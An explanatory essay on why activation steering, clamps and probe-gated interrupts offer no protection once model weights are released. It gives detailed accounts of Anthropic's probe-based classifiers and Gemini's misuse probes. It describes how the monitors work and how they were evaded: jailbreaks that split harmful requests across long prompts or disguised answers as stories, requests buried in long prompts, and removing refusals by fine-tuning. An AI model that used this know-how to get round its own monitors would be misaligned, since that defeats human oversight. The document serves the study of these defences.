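# Why activation steering, clamps and probe-triggered stops give no protection once a model's weights are released

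## What a weights file holds and what the server adds

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while writing an answer. The developer can push those numbers in a chosen direction, keep one quantity within a limit, or monitor them with a small classifier, called a probe, and end the reply when the probe's score gets too high. These methods act while the model runs and don't change its stored files. Developers have begun to use them as safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has probes that can stop its Claude models mid-reply.

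Steering vectors, clamps and probes work as safeguards only while the developer runs the model. Many developers instead publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that training produces, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for governments, puts these open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Once the weights are public, the safeguards can't restrain anyone who chooses to run the model without them. Understanding why takes a rough knowledge of how a model produces text and which parts of that process are in the download.

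### How a model produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Generating a page of text takes several hundred rounds.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each round as a running sum. The program looks up every token in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model has thousands of entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the vector at its own position, and both steps add their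 results to what was there before:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the program multiplies the vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. (The program also rescales the vector at several points, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

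The numbers in the lookup table and in all the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every question. The vectors h_ℓ are the model's activations. The program computes them from the weights and the input text, so a different question gives different activations. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, has 117 billion weights and 36 layers. A program that runs it could therefore read or change the residual stream in at least 36 places, one after each layer.

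Weights do nothing by themselves. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a widely used file format for them as a simple header followed by raw numbers, "with no executable content". The format is designed so that loading a file cannot run hostile code on the downloader's machine. This also means the file cannot contain an executable instruction such as "stop if the score passes 0.5".

A program has to load the weights, multiply them in the right order and pick the tokens. In a commercial service that program is the serving stack, which also schedules requests from many users and returns the text. In closed serving, the developer runs the serving stack on machines it controls, and users see only the inputs and outputs.

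### What is in the download

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, is a typical open release. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* lists four files of weights totalling 15 GB, a configuration file of 813 bytes, about 11 MB of tokenizer files for splitting text into tokens, a description, a licence and a use policy. The configuration file holds the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, according to the *Hub documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models.

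None of these files can run the model. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that even the names of the matrices in a weights file are only conventions until some code interprets them. That code is either a public library or reference code that the developer publishes with the weights. For gpt-oss, Hugging Face offers an example script of about twenty lines that loads the model by name and generates up to 100 new tokens. The person who runs the script can edit any line or write a different script.

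Developers who release a model's weights usually keep most of the rest of the system. Bengio and colleagues note that such developers mostly withhold the training code and data, and that Meta's Llama releases include code for running the model but not for training it. The developer also keeps its own serving stack, including any code that reads or changes activations between layers, and the controls that come with running a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these controls: identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of usage policies.

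A developer could include a steering vector in the download. At a few thousand numbers per layer, it would be tiny next to the 15 GB of weights. But it would have no effect until a program added it to the activations.

### Steering, clamping, probing and stopping

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a finished model. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations during a run. Steering is one kind of serving-time intervention, which is any step in the serving stack that reads or changes activations during a reply without changing the weights.

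In the formulas below, h is the activation vector at one layer for one token, and v is a vector of length 1. The dot product h·v is the projection of h onto v, a number that measures how far h extends in the direction of v.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that the program adds to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets how strong the push is, and its sign sets whether the push goes along v or against it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) treats this kind of steering as the simplest method and compares it with subtler ones. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. For example, a set of polite replies and a set of rude ones would give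 a direction for politeness.

A clamp is a rule that holds the projection at a value or within a limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a formula for a lower limit τ:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Replacing min with max makes τ a ceiling instead of a floor. The direction in that paper separates the model's default assistant manner from other characters it can play. The experimenters saw useful effects only when they clamped several layers at once.

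A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a score. The standard form is logistic:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The probe's weights w and bias b come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless conversations, and its score p lies between 0 and 1. These few numbers are separate from the model's own weights. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the same direction can be used to classify activations, by projecting them onto it, or to control the model, by adding it to them. A probe changes nothing by itself, and becomes a safeguard when the program acts on its score. With a probe-gated interrupt, the program stops the reply, blocks it, or sends it on for a closer check if p passes a threshold.

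Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and suppose v is a direction associated with harmful content. If the activation after some layer is h = (2, 1), its projection on v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

Adding 1.5v, which is (0.9, 1.2), gives (2.9, 2.2) and raises the projection to 3.5. A developer who wanted less harmful content would subtract instead. A clamp with a ceiling of 0 removes the whole projection from the original (2, 1), which gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A probe with weights 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and bias −3, also applied to (2, 1), computes 2.4 + 1.6 − 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the reply stops.

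The methods act differently on other inputs. For h = (−1, 0.5), whose projection is −0.2, the steering vector still adds (0.9, 1.2), because it is the same for every input. The ceiling has no effect, and the probe scores about 0.03, so the reply continues. The order of the instructions also matters. If the probe reads the first activation after the clamp has changed it to (0.8, −0.6), the score is about 0.05 and the interrupt does not fire.

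If the same weights are run in a program without these lines, the next layer receives (2, 1). The model still runs without an error, because the computation that the weights define is complete without those lines.

### Why the intervention does not travel with the weights

The argument about released weights is short.

1. A serving-time intervention is an instruction in the program that runs the model.
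2. Whoever holds the weights chooses the program.
3. So the intervention binds only people who cannot choose the program.

The opening premise is true by definition, and researchers count it as an advantage of steering. Ostermann and colleagues include reversibility among their criteria for a good method because an operator may need to switch an adaptation on or off at short notice. But if the operator can switch an adaptation off, anyone else who runs the model can leave it out.

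Users can choose the program that runs a released model because the release consists of numbers and descriptions, and the code that reads them runs on the user's machine. The licence and use policy can forbid certain uses, and a court might enforce them, but neither technically prevents the model from running.

Casper and colleagues make the same point about every safeguard external to the model, and call it "trivial" for users with access to the model to disable such tools. Usually there is nothing to disable. If the clamp existed only in the developer's serving stack, the person who downloads the weights never had it. Running the model in the ordinary way leaves the clamp out, which takes no skill, extra computing time or bad intentions.

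The developer could also publish the program with the clamp or probe already in it. Some releases include custom Python files, and these might well include a monitor. But a user who does not want the monitor can delete the line that calls it or load the weights with a different library. For some interventions, the developer can instead change the weights themselves. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra for building the removal of a direction into the model's matrices, so that it works without any action by the serving program. The result is no longer a serving-time intervention, and the question becomes how hard it is to undo. An interrupt is harder to build into the weights, because they yield probabilities for the next token, while the program controls whether another token is generated.

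The argument applies however the weights got out. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft.

### What the argument leaves open

This argument applies only to released weights. When a developer serves a closed model, users cannot choose the program that runs it, so a clamp or an interrupt applies to every request the developer wants it to. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes how a provider that serves a model through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests, keeps control of the weights and the program, and can monitor for misuse and update its defences. Users can still try to get round those defences with clever prompts, but they cannot edit the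 program to remove them.

Whether these interventions work when the server applies them is a separate, empirical question. A probe that misses half of the harmful replies will miss them even if the weights are never released. Bengio and colleagues say that monitors that read a model's internal computations can be an efficient way to detect deception, but that current methods lack robustness and reliability.

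The argument also doesn't cover people who leave the defaults in place, and there may be many of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides safeguards into those in the model and those in the scaffolding around it, and counts tools that act on a model's "internal cognition" as scaffolding. The institute agrees that users can trivially disable these tools, but still recommends releasing them because they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because other companies can build them into their products. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

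A firm may download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers with a probe-gated interrupt and sell access. The firm can remove the interrupt at any time, but its customers cannot, so the safeguard binds them as much as it would if the original developer served the model. The protection depends on who chooses the program that runs a given conversation, and for an open-weight model that will often be someone other than the person typing. Publishing such tools has a real benefit for this reason, but it does little about the misuse that worries governments most, since anyone intent on that can run the model themselves.

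### Safeguards that need a server and safeguards that do not

Serving-time interventions are only one part of what developers do to make models safer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, divides existing safeguards into four classes that differ in how much control the developer or provider needs over the environment where the model runs. The table lists them from least control to most.

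| Class of safeguard | Example | Control over deployment it needs | With public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit dangerous capabilities | Filtering texts on biological weapons out of the training data | None, since the effect is in the weights | Comes with the download, but holders of the weights can try to undo it |
| Align behaviour | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | None, for the same reason | Comes with the download, but holders of the weights can try to undo it |
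| Control the running model | Content filters, probes, a second model that edits suspicious outputs | Someone must run the model with the mechanism switched on | Cannot constrain a user who runs the model directly |
| Access protocols | Refusing a user, restricting a model, withdrawing it | The developer must control who can reach the model at all | Cannot apply, since anyone can have a copy |

Dombrowski and colleagues give probes as one example of control. Steering vectors and clamps also count as control when a developer uses them as safeguards, because, like probes, they need a program to carry them out.

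The two classes at the top of the table are trained-in safeguards, which training produces and the weights carry. A person who downloads a model with these safeguards and asks it for something dangerous may well get a refusal. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, as saying that most models, open or closed, go through some safety training. In the same article, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is right about whatever a company does on its servers, but too strong for a model that has learned to refuse.

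CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with the refusals removed. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure how much dangerous capability is exposed when a model loses its safeguards. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate for the released model and for the same model without its safeguards. Across two families of open-weight models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap grew with model size. The measure is a proxy, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from real weapons work. Still, the trend is awkward for developers, because the models that know the most depend most on their safeguards to behave well.

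Bengio and colleagues write that open and closed models can both have safeguards against harmful requests, but that these are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models. They say malicious actors can fine-tune the model for harmful uses, undo its earlier safety training, or remove the parts of the code that prevent such uses. They add that a release is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies, and that a developer who later finds a fault cannot make users install the fix.

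Safeguards differ in how much effort it takes to remove them, which researchers call tamper resistance. Steering vectors, clamps and interrupts are in the serving code, which takes almost no effort to remove. Undoing a trained-in safeguard takes data, computing time and some knowledge, in amounts that vary by safeguard. A serving-time intervention therefore has practically no tamper resistance against someone who holds the weights, however well it works on the developer's own machines.

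## Claude: probes that stop a reply while it is being written

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of using a probe to interrupt a model's reply. The system, from researchers at Anthropic, can cut off a reply from Claude that seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The earlier system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's previous safeguard, which checked text instead of activations. Anthropic wrote a set of rules, called the constitution, about what Claude may help with. It used the rules to generate training examples and fine-tuned separate language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. One of these classifiers checked the user's prompt, and another checked Claude's reply while it was being written.

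*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the newer research, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing found two kinds of attack that got through. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking prompt and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. These attacks also make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right in normal use, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by this spread because it suggests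 that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges each new stretch of the reply together with the prompt. Attackers found it harder to beat, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now had to check the replies.

To save money, the researchers then put a model about a third of the size in front of a newer exchange classifier. This arrangement is a cascade: the small model checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

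1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small model accounts for about 77% of that. Any further large saving had to come from replacing it with something cheaper.

### A score for every token

A probe takes far less computation than a separate classifier because it reads activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

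Anthropic had tried this before. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, because a short dangerous passage gets lost in a long harmless text. (The problem is more serious for Gemini, whose prompts can run to a million tokens.)

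Nobody attacked the probes directly in the study, a large gap that the researchers acknowledged. The test included jailbreaks that people had written to beat other classifiers on other models. Probes might do worse against someone targeting them, in part because they depend on the same model that is being attacked.

The 2026 system uses the same kind of probe with better training. At each token t, the probe computes a raw score, or logit:

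z_t = W·ψ_t + b

This is the standard logistic probe, so σ(z_t) is a probability. ψ_t holds the activations from one layer, or from several layers joined into one longer vector. Of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4%, and probes on fewer layers let through more.

A single odd token can produce a high score for no good reason, so the researchers average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

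z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 9, the average is −2.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.10. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability above 0.99. When the probe runs on a live reply, an exponential moving average smooths the scores by blending each new one into a running average, so the server needs to store only one number.

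Training the probe is harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest of the reply exists. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training treats the paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 0.5 probability of being harmful. A probe trained this way would rate nearly all text as possibly harmful.

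Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to make small:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The constant τ sets how concentrated the weights are on the high scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

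An exchange might have smoothed logits of −4, −3 and 3 at three points. If the exchange is harmful, a plain average of the penalties is about 2.37, nearly all of it from the two early points. The weighted loss gives the last point 99.7% of the weight, and the total falls to about 0.06. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the same logits give a weighted loss of about 3.04, against 1.04 for the plain average. Training should penalize false alarms heavily, since a single flag can end a reply.

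### From a score to a stopped reply

In the full system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. Below a threshold, the reply simply continues. Above it, the server sends the exchange to a text classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Whether the reply stops depends on this combined score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probe gives 1, which is enough to escalate, and the cut-off for the combined score is 0. If the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8 and the reply continues, but if it gives 2, the combined score is 1.45 and the reply stops.

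The probe's output still counts toward the decision after it escalates, because its mistakes differ from the text classifier's. A probe and a text classifier tend to fail on fewer of the same jailbreaks than two text classifiers do, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

A flag blocks the rest of the reply, but the user may already have read some harmful text. A probe reduces this risk because its score is ready as Claude produces the token, while a separate classifier lags at least one step behind. In tests on stored jailbreaks, the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the flag came at any point in the reply. They concede that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

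In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe escalated about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the system flagged 5 for refusal. If the probe could stop replies by itself at the same threshold, it would refuse all 550. Because it only escalates, a false alarm uses some computing time and perhaps delays the reply slightly, and more than 99% of escalated exchanges then continue as normal. The developer can therefore set the threshold low enough to catch weak signs of trouble.

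A miss by the probe is worse than a false alarm, because the text classifier never reads an exchange that the probe lets through. Cunningham and colleagues had already identified this as a weak point of cascades in 2025. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low doesn't have to fool the stronger classifier.

### What the attackers found

Anthropic tested each design by paying outsiders to attack it, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Attackers got eight questions about weapons and had to find one method that would draw detailed answers to all of them. Language models built a rubric from the replies of a model without safeguards, then graded the answers against it. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the grade depends on how many of the rubric's topics an answer covers, how much technical understanding it shows and whether it offers concrete steps.

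An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A method that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, starting with their own version of the 2025 system.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Methods that answered all eight | Compute (first row = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
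|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that fully beat the oldest design. The one method that fully beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the text-only cascade took an average of 33 hours each. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

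The last row has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if the finds are independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the text-only cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, and chance would produce one or none about half the time. The tests also differed. Anthropic changed four of the questions and the payment scheme partway through, began giving attackers practice questions, and guarded different Claude models with different systems. The counts therefore can't show that the probe made Claude harder to attack than the cascade did. They are consistent with the system staying about as hard to beat while the cost of running it fell by a factor of eight.

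Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. In this test, it means a method that gets all eight answers at half the detail an unguarded model gives. Cunningham and colleagues also quote a looser definition from the 2025 work, under which a universal jailbreak works consistently on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got at least six answers, so it arguably meets the looser definition. No method in the bounty program fully beat the text-only cascade, but experts outside the program did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

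### Cost and refusals

The compute result is much firmer. The version with the probe uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Most of the final eightfold reduction comes from switching to a first check that uses almost no compute. The text-only cascade used 0.43 units per exchange, while running the classifier on 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage depends on the model, since the same classifier adds proportionally less to a larger model.

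Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 publication. But the researchers' own version of the old system refused only 0.073%, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. So the probe's clear contribution is needing less compute, and most of the improvement in refusals came before it was added.

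### What runs on Claude today

The 0.05% is the share of queries the system would have refused during a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real conversations without acting on the result. Anthropic calls this "deployment" in its summary, which makes it sound as if the interrupts were live. According to the paper, the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5, but the paper doesn't specify whether it could stop customers' replies.

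Anthropic does run blocking classifiers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that safeguards "based on Constitutional Classifiers" check inputs and outputs in real time on its more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6. It has changed them repeatedly to make them cheaper to run and more robust. It doesn't say there whether they include a probe. Given the savings, it may well use some version of the probe, but "based on" could also describe text classifiers alone.

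According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, all recent frontier models have blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5 also has newer classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and some other subjects. When one of these fires in the Claude app, an Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. For customers who connect their own software, the request is blocked and they get a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards, according to its September *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

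These broader classifiers interrupt legitimate work more than the 0.05% figure might suggest. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

Anthropic may also have used steering briefly. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a page on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, reports that the card's first version listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic used, without telling users, to limit help with building frontier AI models. The card's changelog confirms that Anthropic replaced the original safeguard in this area two days after publication, but it doesn't mention steering.

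These safeguards can also fail by accident. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that bugs in the serving software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations ran without the blocking classifiers for eleven months, until April 2026, so Claude could evidently keep answering without them. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report on Webull, a trading platform.

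Anthropic also deliberately leaves the classifiers off for some users. Its February report describes up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. Anthropic is also willing to serve government customers with security clearances without requiring the classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of safeguards being separate from a model's weights. They have the same weights, but Anthropic sells them under different names because it serves them with different safeguards.

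### Which parts are in Claude's weights

Anthropic has not published the weights of these models. If it did, or if someone stole them, the system would divide as follows.

| Part | Where it is | What someone with only Claude's weights would have |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Claude's weights | The refusals, which they could try to remove |
| Gaps left by removing dangerous training data | Claude's weights | The gaps, which they could try to fill |
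| Activations that the probe reads | Computed from Claude's weights during a run | The same activations, with no probe reading them |
| The probe's W and b | Separate numbers | Nothing |
| The text classifier | A separate model with its own weights | Nothing |
| Smoothing, thresholds, the combined score and the stop | Code in the serving stack | Nothing |
| Exemptions, account checks and fixes for new jailbreaks | Anthropic's staff and systems | Nothing |

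The probe detects a signal that Claude's weights produce, and a copied model would still produce it. A thief could train a new probe to detect that signal, but one who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

Anthropic's risk assessment lists stealing the weights "to obtain a private model" without these safeguards as one of the ways a person might get sustained help with a weapon. Anthropic thinks most attackers would find the theft very hard, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker could use fine-tuning to restore what the company had removed from the training data. In June, Anthropic went further, writing that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

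With the first system's classifiers running, 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had only the refusals it learned in training. A thief would get those refusals but not the classifiers, so the figures give a rough idea of how much protection would be lost.

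## Gemini: misuse probes on prompts of up to a million tokens

Google also runs probes on its own servers to catch people who try to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. A Gemini prompt can hold a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a standard probe almost never detects such a request, and they designed probes that usually do. They write that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, which may not be the exact ones they tested.

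The tested probes read only the prompt, whereas the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ monitors the reply as Claude writes it. As Gemini 2.5 Flash processes the prompt, the probe computes a score from the activations at a layer halfway through the model. If the score passes a threshold, the server can intervene before Gemini answers. Cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like requests from defenders, and both look like ordinary programming.

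### How a long prompt hides a short request

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

f = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

Here x_j is the activation vector for token j, and n is the number of tokens in the prompt.

Suppose harmless tokens score −1, the tokens of a harmful request score 8, and the threshold is 0. If a request of 50 tokens follows 50 harmless ones, the average is (400 − 50) / 100 = 3.5, and the probe flags the prompt. If the same request follows 99,950 harmless tokens, the average is (400 − 99,950) / 100,000 = −0.9955, which is only 0.0045 above the average for a prompt with no harmful request. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since the averages of real harmless prompts vary by far more than that.

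An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter. This helps less than one might expect. If each harmful token in the long prompt gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens still carry under 5% of the total weight, and the score is about −0.57. (The paper at one point blames attention probes for too many false alarms on long prompts, but its results show the opposite: no false alarms there, and 87.88% of attacks missed.)

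The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for most of their experiments averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

s_t = (α_(t−9)·v_(t−9) + … + α_t·v_t) / (α_(t−9) + … + α_t)

score = the largest s_t in the prompt

Here v_t is the score of token t, and α_t is its attention weight. In the example, with equal weights, any window inside the harmful request averages 8, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. As in Anthropic's system, averaging over neighbouring tokens also keeps a single odd token from setting off the probe. The Gemini researchers took the idea of using the maximum over rolling windows from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues and combined it with attention.

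Taking a maximum also has a drawback, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless window had a one in a million chance of scoring too high, and the windows were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time. The researchers saw this problem with a simpler design that keeps the highest single-token scores. One version flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and another flagged 82.14%.

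### Nine ways to be wrong

Kramár and colleagues measured nine error rates. Four are false-alarm rates for short ordinary prompts, long ordinary prompts, harmless security questions in a single message, and harmless security questions over a whole conversation. The other five are rates of missed attacks: short requests, requests buried in long prompts, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model has rewritten to disguise them.

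The researchers deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, because a probe in a real product will be run on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. The ordinary prompts used for training and testing came from different Google services. The researchers set the thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to code, then tested on coding prompts. They made the long prompts by padding short ones with public code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

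A single threshold has to balance all these errors, so the researchers chose the one with the lowest weighted average error. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 prompts were an attack, then in a million short prompts the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts.

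The table gives some of the error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed rewritten attacks | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
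| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

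The combined errors match the individual rates if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the combined error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the probe would look somewhat worse compared with Flash.

The plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Poor training may account for some of its errors, since the researchers had tuned their training for much larger probes, and on other data their linear probe did worse than a similar one from earlier research. But poor training can't explain why the probe missed nearly every attack once the prompt was long. The moving average, which Anthropic's researchers had proposed in 2025, missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but it also flagged 13.55% of long ordinary prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

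Rolling windows cut the misses on long prompts to 3.03% without as many false alarms, but they did little to catch disguised requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and an automated grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 183 of these 431 attacks (42.46%) and 26.25% of the attacks that built up over a conversation.

The researchers did not tailor the rewritten attacks to this probe. They first built an attacker that tried again after each failure, found it not significantly better than a single rewrite, and used the simpler method. They concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. The 42.46% therefore measures what disguises achieve with fairly little effort, and a determined attacker who studied the probe might do better.

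In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower combined error than any of the probes, although the paper claims in places that its best probes outperform language models. The margins of error are wide, so the introduction's word, "comparable", is a fair description. Flash missed about half as many of the rewritten attacks as the selected probe did.

### What the probe saves

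The probe's main advantage is its low cost. It does about as well as a language-model classifier at less than one ten-thousandth of the price, though getting the activations out of the serving engine may cause some delay. Using a second model of similar ability to check every prompt could double the cost of the service.

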